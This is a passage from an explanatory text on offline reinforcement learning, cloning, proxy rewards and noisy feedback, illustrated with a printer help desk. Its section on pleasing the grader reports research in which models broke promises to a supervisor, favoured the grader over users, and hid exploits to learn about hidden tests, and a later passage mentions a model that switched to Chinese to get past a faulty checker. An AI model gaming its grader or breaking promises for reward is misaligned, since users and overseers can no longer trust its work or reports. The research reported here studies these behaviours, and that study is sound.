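This update can combine parts of different conversations, which researchers call *stitching*. Suppose one agent finds a fault quickly but sends the wrong instructions. Another asks irrelevant questions first, then finds the same fault and fixes it. The learner can join the first agent's opening to the second agent's ending, even though nobody in the log did both. This only works if the context is a summary such as "fault found", because two full transcripts are almost never the same.

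### Coverage and the two guarantees

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare pessimistic learning with cloning. Their results depend on how well the log covers good behaviour, which they measure with a coefficient C*:

C* = the largest value of d*(x, a) / μ(x, a)

Here d*(x, a) is the fraction of the time the best policy would be in context x and take action a, and μ(x, a) is the fraction of the log made up of that pair. If the log comes from the best policy, C* is 1. At the help desk, the best policy always sends B, which makes up 20% of the log, so C* is 1/0.2 = 5. If the agents never sent B, C* would be infinite.

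Suppose there are |S| possible contexts, the horizon is H, the log has N rows, and the total reward is at most 1. Kumar and colleagues prove these upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy, leaving out constants and logarithms:

Cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

Pessimistic offline learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

The term (C* − 1)H/2 allows for the demonstrators' own mistakes, and more data does not reduce it. Both terms for offline learning shrink as the log grows. For 100 contexts, a horizon of 10 and a million rows, the bounds are:

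| C* | Cloning | Pessimistic offline learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 1.01 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| 5 | No guarantee (above 1) | 0.076 |

A method can do much better than its guarantee. At the help desk, where H is 1, the cloning bound is above 2, but the clone falls short by only 0.16. The factor of H in |S|H/N also matters less than it appears to, because N counts single replies. With n conversations of H replies each, N = nH, so the term is roughly |S|/n. This fits Foster and colleagues' finding that a clone's error need not grow with the horizon.

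#### The tie on perfect demonstrations

When C* is exactly 1, cloning has the better guarantee, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on |S|H/N in the worst case. A perfect demonstrator always takes the best action, so a clone goes wrong only in contexts missing from the log. The log has no rewards for those contexts either, so a learner that uses rewards also has to guess.

Real logs rarely have a C* of exactly 1, because people make mistakes and conditions change. If customers start asking more often about a new printer, C* rises above 1 even if every logged reply was the best possible. In small simulated mazes, cloning did best on perfect data, but offline learning did much better when the starting positions differed from those in the log.

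#### Critical decisions

Rewards can also help when only a few decisions matter. An agent can greet a customer in many ways without affecting the result, but telling the customer to wipe the printer's memory might be disastrous. Kumar and colleagues call a context *critical* if few of the available actions are nearly as good as the best one. Their examples include a robot grasping an object and a robot passing through a narrow doorway.

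A learner with rewards can discover that most greetings work equally well and use any of them, while a clone has to learn the agents' exact habits. Kumar and colleagues show that a form of offline learning can do at least as well as cloning when each conversation has about one critical decision. However, they assume the log contains enough examples of every action in every context, which a log of expert behaviour would rarely provide.

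#### Learning from imperfect behaviour

Flawless agents leave no examples of how to recover from a mistake. Agents who sometimes forget to ask which printer the customer has do leave some, because their log shows which later replies rescued the conversation. A clone would copy the forgetting too, but a learner with accurate rewards can use the same rows to avoid the mistake, and to recover if it happens. (Wrong rewards are a different problem from imperfect actions.)

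Kumar and colleagues make this precise by assuming that the log devotes at least a share b of its rows to every context and action that the best policy uses at least b/H of the time. The bound for offline learning is then:

√(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C*|S|/N

They conclude that the shortfall grows in proportion to √H, compared with H for cloning an expert. But for this they set b to √H/N, which makes the bound larger than 1 and therefore uninformative. Other values of b are more useful. With a b of 0.001, a million contexts, a horizon of 100 and 100 million rows, the bound is about 0.06 + 0.01C*, compared with 1 for cloning a perfect expert. With only a thousand contexts, the bound for cloning would be 0.001, making cloning the safer choice. In theory, varied data is therefore better mainly when there are too many contexts for demonstrations to cover.

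#### Cloning only the successes

A simpler way to use rewards is to clone only the highest-scoring conversations, as developers sometimes do with a language model's own answers. This filtering can lower C*, but it leaves less data. It also discards good replies from failed conversations and keeps bad replies from successful ones. The help-desk clone trained only on solved cases had this problem because half of the A replies passed the filter. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the bound for filtered cloning still grows in proportion to H.

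Another method estimates how good each action would be if the original agents made all later decisions, then shifts the policy towards the better actions once. Kumar and colleagues show that repeating this improvement can work much better when the log contains few good actions. In their tests on seven Atari games, full offline learning, which repeats the improvement, clearly outperformed the one-step method.

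### The 2022 experiments

The main experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions that the log doesn't support. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to complete several steps that ended with grasping an object. These are the success rates, with the same amount of data in every column:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
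|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the noisy data. Switching from cloning to tuned CQL on expert data added 9 to 32 percentage points, while switching CQL from expert to noisy data added 40 to 62. The conditions were favourable, because the demonstrator was a script whose random errors covered many situations, and the rewards were accurate.

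Results on human demonstrations were mixed. Tuned CQL succeeded more often than cloning at hammering (78% to 71%) but less often at opening a door (79% to 86%). The two were almost equal at turning a pen, and neither succeeded at moving an object to a target. Each result comes from only three training runs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on the first three tasks.

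### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments support the idea that rewards help most when the data are of mixed quality. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained one network to control 16 simulated walking robots. They compared cloning with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which copies logged actions but gives more weight to those with better estimated results. The table shows the average reward:

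| Log | Cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, walking forward | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Expert, walking backward | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Whole training history, forward | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Whole training history, backward | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| 70% early training, forward | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| 70% early training, backward | 41.4 | 38.7 |

IQL tied with cloning on expert data and won on three of the four mixed logs. But unlike in Kumar and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, no method did as well with imperfect data as cloning did with the same amount of expert data. This may be partly because the robots interfered with one another's training. On the forward log with 70% early data, one humanoid robot scored 54 when IQL trained it alone and 6 when it shared a network with the others.

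Offline learning can also fail when the log covers too few situations. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) added failed attempts or aimless play by people to a smaller set of expert demonstrations. CQL, which did so well in 2022, beat cloning of the expert data in only one of 11 comparisons. In a real furniture-assembly task, attaching a lampshade, cloning succeeded 17.5% of the time and CQL never did.

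Huang and colleagues attribute this to a failure of stitching. Two robot movements almost never pass through exactly the same position, so the learner can't connect a failed attempt to a successful one. Their method, RISE, lets the policy use actions from similar situations. It beat cloning in all 11 comparisons and raised the lampshade success rate to 82.5%. The rewards were 1 for every step of an expert demonstration and 0 for everything else. RISE still has trouble when the expert and non-expert data don't overlap, and its users need to know which movements require precision.

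Very long tasks remain difficult even with far more data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested cloning and three offline reinforcement learning methods on four long simulated tasks, with datasets of up to a billion rows. No method solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest. This weakens the 2022 conclusion that offline reinforcement learning is the better choice for long horizons, at least for standard methods.

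The comparison also depends on the quality of the clone, which varies greatly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones on unlimited simulated demonstrations. Clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. In other tests, clones kept improving even as they overfitted their data. Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting when they trained clones on the human demonstrations, so they may have underestimated cloning.

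Park and Levine also argue that human demonstrations differ from most scripted ones. People follow a narrow range of paths, and their next movement depends on what they have just been doing, while many scripts get their variety from random noise. This could help explain why Kumar and colleagues saw large gains with scripted data and almost none with human demonstrations.

According to Park and Levine, large-scale robot control still relies mainly on cloning, but some developers now use outcomes as well. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task while people record whether it succeeds and sometimes step in to correct it. A second network predicts how close the robot is to finishing, and the developers use its predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected. The main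 model learns to copy all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the developers set the label to "better".

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. Because the robot made new attempts during training, the gains can't be credited to the original log alone. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated the effects of logged data and new attempts for similar robot models. Models trained only on logged data performed to a limited degree in unfamiliar conditions. Combining the logged data with new attempts preserved the strong performance of ordinary reinforcement learning and made training substantially more efficient.

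## What can serve as ground truth

*Ground truth* is the record we treat as correct when we train or judge a learner. Suppose a help-desk agent sends a customer the short fix (A), and the printer still doesn't work. For a clone, the ground truth is the agent's choice, so a clone that predicted A was right. For a learner trained on outcomes, it is what happened to the printer, so the same reply counts as a failure.

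Most examples so far assumed accurate feedback, so it didn't matter who decided that a problem was solved, or how. In practice, somebody has to choose a measure of success, and some researchers doubt that a model trained on text has one.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, set out this doubt in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

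1. Learning requires a goal.
2. A goal makes some actions right, namely the ones that earn reward.
3. Text records what people said in a situation, but not what followed.
4. A model that imitates text therefore has no standard for what it should say. In Sutton's words, "There's no ground truth in large language models".

On the first premise, Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a real goal, because predicting a token doesn't influence it. But a learner doesn't always need to influence what it predicts. A weather forecaster can't change tomorrow's weather but can still check the forecast against it. Sutton accepts this elsewhere in the interview when he says that a learner can build a model of the world by predicting what will happen and then looking, without relying on reward. So the first premise is true of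 learning how to act, but not of learning to predict. The next token is a good ground truth for predictions about what people write.

The second premise is fair, but it doesn't specify which goal to choose. Sutton calls the reward function arbitrary and gives winning at chess and a squirrel finding nuts as examples. If the help desk rewards a learner each time a customer ticks "solved", the right reply by this definition is the one that gets the most ticks, even if some customers tick the box out of politeness.

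The third premise is too strong. A help-desk transcript often contains the customer's next message as well as the agent's reply, and a model trained on the whole transcript learns to predict both. Repair forums and medical case reports also describe consequences. Sutton said that language models make no real prediction of how a person will respond. When Patel pointed out that you can ask them for one, Sutton answered that they don't change when the prediction turns out wrong. That is true of a model whose weights stay fixed after release, but it is an objection to stopping learning and doesn't show that the training data had no ground truth.

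A weaker version of the premise holds. Text contains people's reports of the results of actions they chose, often for reasons they didn't write down. A model that predicts the transcripts perfectly can therefore still mispredict the results of its own replies. Predicting those results accurately wouldn't change what it sends, because a model trained to imitate the agents copies their mix of replies even if the step-by-step guide (B) solves more problems.

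### Imitation as a starting point

*Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, October 2025) describes imitation as "short horizon RL", meaning reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. This description of the training is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Sutton, because the model is rewarded for agreeing with the writer and no policy can score better than the writer's own.

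Patel concedes that predicting what a person would say is not ground truth in Sutton's sense. He thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. His evidence is that developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write working applications, and that they could not have done this without first training on human text.

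A clone is a better starting point than a learner that chooses at random, because it succeeds often enough to learn from the reward. Suppose a task has 20 steps with ten options each, only one option is right at each step, and the reward comes at the end. A learner that starts by choosing at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost certainly never get a reward. A clone that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1.2% of attempts, which gives it about 12 successes to learn from in 1,000 attempts.

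Sutton agrees that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but says that in the past, researchers who did so became attached to that knowledge, and methods that learned from experience overtook them. AlphaGo, for example, started from human games of Go, and the stronger AlphaZero did without them. Patel replies that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games did no great harm. Go is also unusually easy to start learning without human examples. One side wins every game, so even two players who move at random produce a reward, whereas random actions in the 20-step task don't guarantee one.

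### Sutton's position in 2026

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen, John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about the new company, Oak Lab, Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He says prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, but in practice they have conflicted. His main complaint now is that a model's weights never change while people use it. Javed, his co-founder, mentions the code editor Cursor as an exception, because it updates its autocomplete model using data from many users at once.

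According to the Chinese news report *强化学习之父* (金, 2026), Sutton repeated his 2025 view about goals at a conference in July. He said that language models are limited because they lack a goal and a reward signal, and that they struggle to check facts for themselves.

That describes imitation, but developers now also train models on outcomes that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or the proof-checking language Lean accepts a proof. Sutton has always allowed for this to some extent. In 2025 he agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and in the July talk he cited AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics, as evidence that learning from experience works. He considers mathematics a special case because we already know its rules, whereas a learner in the physical world has to discover the consequences of its actions.

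His argument therefore applies to the imitation stage of training and to tasks that nobody knows how to check. Even when a task can be checked, as Patel notes, people design the environments in which models practise, so people still decide which results count.

### What each candidate measures

The help desk could use any of these as its ground truth:

| Candidate | What it measures | How it could mislead the desk |
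|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's action | What an agent chose | Agents usually send A, although B solves more problems |
| Expert label | Which reply an expert thinks is best | The expert prefers a thorough reply that customers don't finish reading |
| Majority of raters | Which reply most raters think is best | The raters all believe the same outdated manual |
| User's rating | What the customer thought when asked | The customer answers before trying the fix |
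| Automatic check | Whether the result passes a fixed test | The printer reports that it is online but prints blank pages |
| Delayed outcome | What had happened by a later date | The customer stops complaining because they bought a new printer |
| Randomised trial | The average effect of a reply on some recorded result | The trial records ratings instead of repairs |

An expert label can be either a definition or a forecast. If a company decides which department handles each type of ticket, a label from the person who wrote the rules defines the correct answer. But an expert's claim that reply B will fix a printer is a forecast, which the outcome can contradict. One failure is weak evidence against the expert, because B fails for 30% of customers even though it is the better reply. If B failed more often than reply A over several hundred randomly assigned customers, we should trust the outcomes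 over the expert.

Automatic checks vary in how much they cover. A proof checker is very reliable, but the statement it checks may not be the one the user meant to prove. Software tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include.

Delayed outcomes are often closest to what people care about, but a learner may need a signal sooner. Sutton's solution is a *value function*, which predicts the eventual outcome. When a chess player captures a piece, the predicted chance of winning goes up, and the learner treats that increase as an immediate reward. The prediction is also a proxy, but the learner corrects it as games finish, which doesn't happen with a fixed proxy such as a same-day rating.

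A randomised trial removes hidden confounding, but somebody still has to choose which result to record. The best evidence for the desk would come from a randomised trial that checks some weeks later whether the printers work.

### Combining several raters

When no outcome is available, developers often ask several people to judge each answer and take the majority view. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

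A simple majority gives every rater the same vote, which is wasteful if some are much better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. They had in mind clinicians who record different answers for the same patient. Their method works like this:

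1. Make a first guess at the right answers, for example by taking the majority view.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the right answer is yes, and when it is no.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each right answer, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

It may seem odd that this can work without an answer key, but agreement between raters contains a lot of information. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. We don't know these figures, but we can see that the first two raters agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Let s be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, and c be twice a pair's rate of agreement minus 1. If the mistakes are independent, c for each pair is the product of the two raters'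 values of s. With three pairs, we can solve for each rater:

s₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃) = √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8

This correctly gives the first rater an accuracy of 90%. We have to assume the raters are right more often than not, because three raters who were usually wrong could agree equally often. A majority vote among the three would be right 87.6% of the time, so the desk would do better to rely on the first rater alone. When the other two outvote the first rater, the first rater is still right 60% of the time.

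The method fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the second and third raters are each right 80% of the time but always give the same answer because they use the same outdated manual, and each agrees with the first rater on 74% of cases. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 100% and the first rater's at 74%, although the first rater is really the best of the three. Adding more raters who use the same manual would make this worse. Checking the answers for 100 customers against what actually happened would probably expose the problem, since the two raters would be wrong on about 20 of them.

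### When a proxy ranks the actions backwards

A proxy can agree with the real outcome for most customers and still favour the wrong action. Suppose the desk asks for a thumbs-up on the day. Customers like the short fix because it is quick, and many find the long guide tiresome:

| Reply | Thumbs-up if solved | Thumbs-up if unsolved | Thumbs-up overall | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short fix | 90% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
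| B, step-by-step guide | 70% | 20% | 55% | 70% |

A learner that maximises ratings will always send A, and its success rate will be 50%, compared with 54% for the agents and 70% for always sending B. An analyst who checked only the relationship between ratings and outcomes in the original log would miss this and conclude that ratings are a decent substitute for the outcome, because 85% of customers with solved problems give a thumbs-up, compared with 55% of the others.

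Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. It doesn't depend on hidden confounding, because the agents here choose at random. A randomised trial that gave each reply to 500 customers and recorded ratings would put A ahead by about 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. That estimate would be accurate, but ratings are the wrong thing to measure.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that chooses which push notification to send each user. The company cares about *conversions*, such as purchases or bookings, but these can take weeks, so it needs a faster signal to learn from.

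A simulation with five messages shows how badly a proxy can fail. The proxy was the real outcome plus some noise and a bonus for each message, and the worst message got the largest bonus. Case by case, the proxy and the real outcome had a rank correlation of +0.77. Across the averages for the five messages, the correlation was −1.0, so the proxy ranked them in exactly the reverse order. On the real outcome, a policy that maximised the proxy scored 50% below random choice and 67% below the best message.

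When Lee and colleagues reversed the bonuses to favour the better messages, the case-by-case correlation barely changed (+0.80), but the policy found the best message. We can therefore learn very little from the case-by-case correlation about whether a proxy is safe to maximise.

Lee and colleagues designed the simulation to contain the paradox, so it can't show how often the paradox occurs. They also produced it with real public data on seven types of forest cover. The task was to name the type, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence in each one. They trained the classifier with a common adjustment for unbalanced data, which gives rare types more weight. Without the adjustment, picking the type with the highest confidence was 50% more accurate than always naming the most common type. At the strongest setting, it was 83% less accurate, and the correlation across types fell from +1.0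 to −0.82.

Lee and colleagues recommend checking the correlation across actions, but this can also miss problems. At a middle setting, the policy was already 27% less accurate than always naming the most common type, while the correlation across types was still +0.21. The check is better at detecting a complete reversal than a proxy that has merely become bad.

The evidence from Thumbtack's live system is weaker. A same-day signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with conversions across five messages, and measuring the signal over a longer period reversed the sign. Lee and colleagues call this result an anecdote, and with only five messages, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time.

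### Checking a proxy before using it

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for a team choosing a proxy and a policy. At the help desk, they would look like this:

1. *Alignment.* Take an older log whose delayed outcomes have now arrived. Calculate each reply's average on the proxy and on the real outcome, and reject the proxy if it clearly puts the replies in the opposite order.
2. *Tool-fit.* Find out whether choosing a reply for each customer works better than sending everyone the best single reply.
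3. *Learnability.* Replay a randomised log one row at a time to see how quickly a learner would improve with this proxy.
4. *Off-policy hygiene.* Use a doubly robust estimate with a correctly calculated interval, and accept that the log may be too small to detect a modest improvement.
5. *Delay budgeting.* Add up how long the proxy and the real outcome take to arrive before promising anyone a result.

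The learnability check matters because two proxies can favour the same policy but lead a learner to it at different speeds. In one simulation, the first proxy was available for every case and the second for only 10% of them. A learner trained on the full log did equally well with either. When it learned as the cases arrived, it was 50 percentage points ahead early on with the first proxy.

Comparing policies only with random choice can also be misleading. In a simulation where every user needed the same message, a personalised policy beat random choice by 11.6%. All of the gain came from using better messages rather than from personalisation.

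The fourth check guards against estimates that look precise but are wrong, like the one from the help desk's outdated model. On about 10,000 rows of the ZOZOTOWN log, Lee and colleagues found that the direct method's 95% interval did not contain the true click rate. Intervals from importance weighting were about 20 times as wide, but they contained the true rate.

Thumbtack later used the proxy chosen by these checks in a new live test. The results again suggested that a one-day signal would have promoted messages that did poorly over 25 days, but there was no overall effect on the business. Lee and colleagues think this is because the messages were too similar for the choice to matter much. They did not randomly assign users to the old and new proxies, which would have been a much better test. They also say that passing all five checks only shows that a proxy is worth trying live.

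### When the model learns to please the grader

A model might learn to pursue the reward instead of the real outcome, even when the two agree throughout training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models do what they expect will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. It cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

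A model that aims to help the user and a model that aims to satisfy the grader will give the same answers as long as the user and the grader want the same thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues created disagreements:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another.
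2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They measured how much more often a style appeared when the documents said that the grader preferred it.

The documents always describe two parties with opposite preferences. If they described only the grader's preference, a model optimizing to help users might adopt the same style by inferring that users liked it too.

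Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, who represented the developer. Results changed comparatively little when users and leadership disagreed with each other. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

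They then used documents about honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
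| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it was fine-tuned on any documents, so the 87% is close to its normal behaviour. The 9% is more revealing because it suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. The gap between the two columns was also much larger for the late version in a second test, on falsifying reports.

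Later versions may have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so been more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither explanation accounts for the results, although they can't rule out that something in the documents favoured the grader. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests, a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The results apply to o3 before safety training, and mostly to coding, so we can't infer from them how the released model behaves.

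If models do learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, adding more varied training tasks may not help. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will get full marks on the new tasks too, so training on them won't correct this behavior.

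## How errors in feedback change what is learned

Even when the help desk has settled on its ground truth, which is whether the printer works, its log will contain mistakes. Agents sometimes send a reply by accident, which we can call a *slip*, and customers sometimes tick the wrong box. Wrong ticks are *random errors* if they are equally common whichever reply the customer received, and *dependent errors* if they are more common after one reply than the other. A longer log helps only with random errors.

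### Slips in the demonstrated actions

Suppose the agents know that the step-by-step guide (B) is better and try to always send it, but 20% of the time they click the wrong button and send the short fix (A). A clone copies these mistakes at the rate they occur, so it solves 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66% of problems, however long the log is. Always sending the guide, as the agents intended, would solve 70%.

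A learner that takes the most common action, instead of copying the mix of actions, always sends B and gets back to 70%. This works as long as the intended reply remains the most common one in every context and there are enough examples for it to outnumber the slips. If a question appears only once and the recorded reply is a slip, the learner copies the slip. With five examples of the same question, there is still about a 6% chance that most of them are slips.

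The same rule lowers performance on the original log, where the agents usually send A. Always sending A solves 50% of problems, compared with 54% for an ordinary clone. Both sets of demonstrations have an 80/20 split, and neither shows whether the 20% are mistakes or better choices. The developer has to learn this from another source, such as accurate feedback, which turns the slips into useful trials of the other reply.

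### Random errors in the feedback

Now return to the original log, where the agents choose at random and send A to 80% of customers. Suppose that 20% of customers with a solved problem report it as unsolved, and 10% of those with an unsolved problem report it as solved. If a reply truly solves a share p of problems, its reported success rate is:

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

That gives 0.45 for A and 0.59 for B. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14, but B is still ahead.

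Let e₁ be the chance that a customer reports a solved problem as unsolved, and e₀ the chance that a customer reports an unsolved one as solved. If p is the true rate of solved problems, the reported rate is e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p. Ranking by reported rate therefore matches ranking by true rate whenever e₀ + e₁ < 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the reports contain no information about p, and if it is above 1, the ranking reverses.

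#### Surrogate rewards

A learner that only has to choose between A and B can use these reports as they are. The errors matter more when the desk compares the reported rates with figures from another source. If technicians had verified that a telephone service solves 62% of problems, the service would look better than B, which solves 70% but is reported to solve 59%.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out a correction for classifiers. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied it to rewards and called the result a *surrogate reward*. The idea is to replace the usual scores of 1 and 0 with two other numbers, u for a report of "solved" and v for a report of "unsolved", so that the errors cancel out on average. At the help desk, the two numbers have to satisfy:

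0.8u + 0.2v = 1 (when the problem is solved)

0.1u + 0.9v = 0 (when it is not)

The solution is u = 1.286 and v = −0.143. For any error rates that add up to less than 1, the formulas are:

u = (1 − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

v = −e₀ / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

With these scores, A's average is 0.45 × 1.286 − 0.55 × 0.143 = 0.50 and B's is 0.59 × 1.286 − 0.41 × 0.143 = 0.70, which are the true success rates.

The correction can also change decisions, as in the classification problems that Natarajan and colleagues studied. Suppose a program predicts whether B will solve a given customer's problem, and answers "yes" if the chance is above 50%. If it were trained on the uncorrected reports, it would answer "yes" only when the true chance was above 57%, the point at which the reported rate reaches 50%. It would wrongly answer "no" for a customer with a 55% chance, however many reports it had. On an artificial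 dataset with 40% of the labels wrong, the corrected methods of Natarajan and colleagues classified over 88% of cases correctly.

#### The cost in data

The corrected scores are further apart than 1 and 0, so their averages are noisier. For B, the variance of a single score rises from 0.21 to 0.49, and the desk would need about 2.4 times as many cases to measure B's success rate as precisely as before. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a form of Q-learning, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of the order of:

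1 / (1 − e₀ − e₁)²

This is about 2 at the help desk. It would be 25 if both error rates were 40% and 100 if both were 45%. The original 1,000 rows are still enough to choose a reply, because the corrected lead of B over A is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.056.

The formulas require the error rates, which the desk may not know. Wang and colleagues can estimate them when the same action in the same context always earns the same true reward. Any disagreement between repeated reports must then be error, and a majority vote gives a first guess at the truth, much as in Dawid and Skene's method for raters. In tests on five Atari games with error rates of 10% and 30%, surrogate rewards raised the average score of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by more than 80%. But this estimation method doesn't work at the help desk, because the short fix actually works for some customers and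 fails for others. Reported rates of 45% and 59% could equally come from accurate reports about two worse replies.

#### Random errors in training language models

The quantity 1 − e₀ − e₁ also appears in research on language models that learn from an automatic checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such training. In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to this quantity, so learning stops when it is 0 and goes backwards when it is negative. Some results fit this well. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models still reached 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% with error-free rewards. When they flipped half of the rewards, the model learned nothing.

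The formula does not capture every effect of these errors. In the same study, a model from Meta's Llama family collapsed when the researchers flipped only 30% of the rewards. In an experiment on writing code, models scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With 1 − e₀ − e₁ set to 0.3, they scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly wrong rejections and 14.6 when they were mostly wrong acceptances, although the formula treats the two as equally harmful. Slower learning can also become a permanent loss, because developers eventually stop training and often add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

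### Errors that depend on the action

Suppose the short fix often turns off the printer's warning light for an hour, and customers report success before it comes back on. Half of A's failures now appear in the log as successes, while the other error rates stay the same. A's reported success rate becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

| Reply | Truly solved | Reported, with random errors | Reported, with dependent errors |
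|---|---|---|---|
| A, short fix | 50% | 45% | 65% |
| B, step-by-step guide | 70% | 59% | 59% |

Customers forgave the short fix more readily than the other reply when it failed, so their thumbs-up ratings ranked the two replies backwards. A learner trained on those ratings prefers the worse reply.

More data makes the mistake more likely. With 100 rows, B would come out ahead by chance about one time in three. With 1,000 rows, A would come out ahead about 94% of the time, and with 10,000, almost certainly.

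Surrogate rewards don't help if they use the wrong error rates. The scores of 1.286 and −0.143 raise A's estimate to 0.79, which widens its lead over B. The correct scores for A, based on its own error rates, are 1.67 and −1.67. They bring its average back to 0.50, but the desk would need about ten times as many cases of A as with accurate reports for the same precision.

A learner may also adapt its behaviour to errors in the feedback. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment in which the checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

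#### Why the log cannot reveal the error

At least three explanations fit reported success rates of 65% for A and 59% for B:

| Explanation | A truly solves | B truly solves |
|---|---|---|
| Every report is accurate | 65% | 59% |
| Both replies have the random error rates given earlier | 79% | 70% |
| Half of A's failures look like successes, and the other rates are unchanged | 50% | 70% |

Each possible row has the same probability of appearing in the log under all three explanations, so, as with hidden confounding, no calculation on those rows can provide evidence for one explanation over another. Recording the propensities doesn't help, because the agents in this example already choose at random.

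The desk needs a little information from outside the log. For each reply, it could phone 50 customers a few weeks after they reported success and ask whether the printer still works. About 47 of the customers who received B would say yes, compared with about 31 of those who received A. If the desk also called some customers who reported failure, it would have enough information to correct both success rates.

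### Flipped preferences

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of ratings. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on these pairs. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is:

L(w, l) = −log σ(βh)

h = log[π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] − log[π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)]

Here π₀ is the model before this training, and h measures how far the new model π has shifted towards the preferred answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the training keeps π close to π₀.

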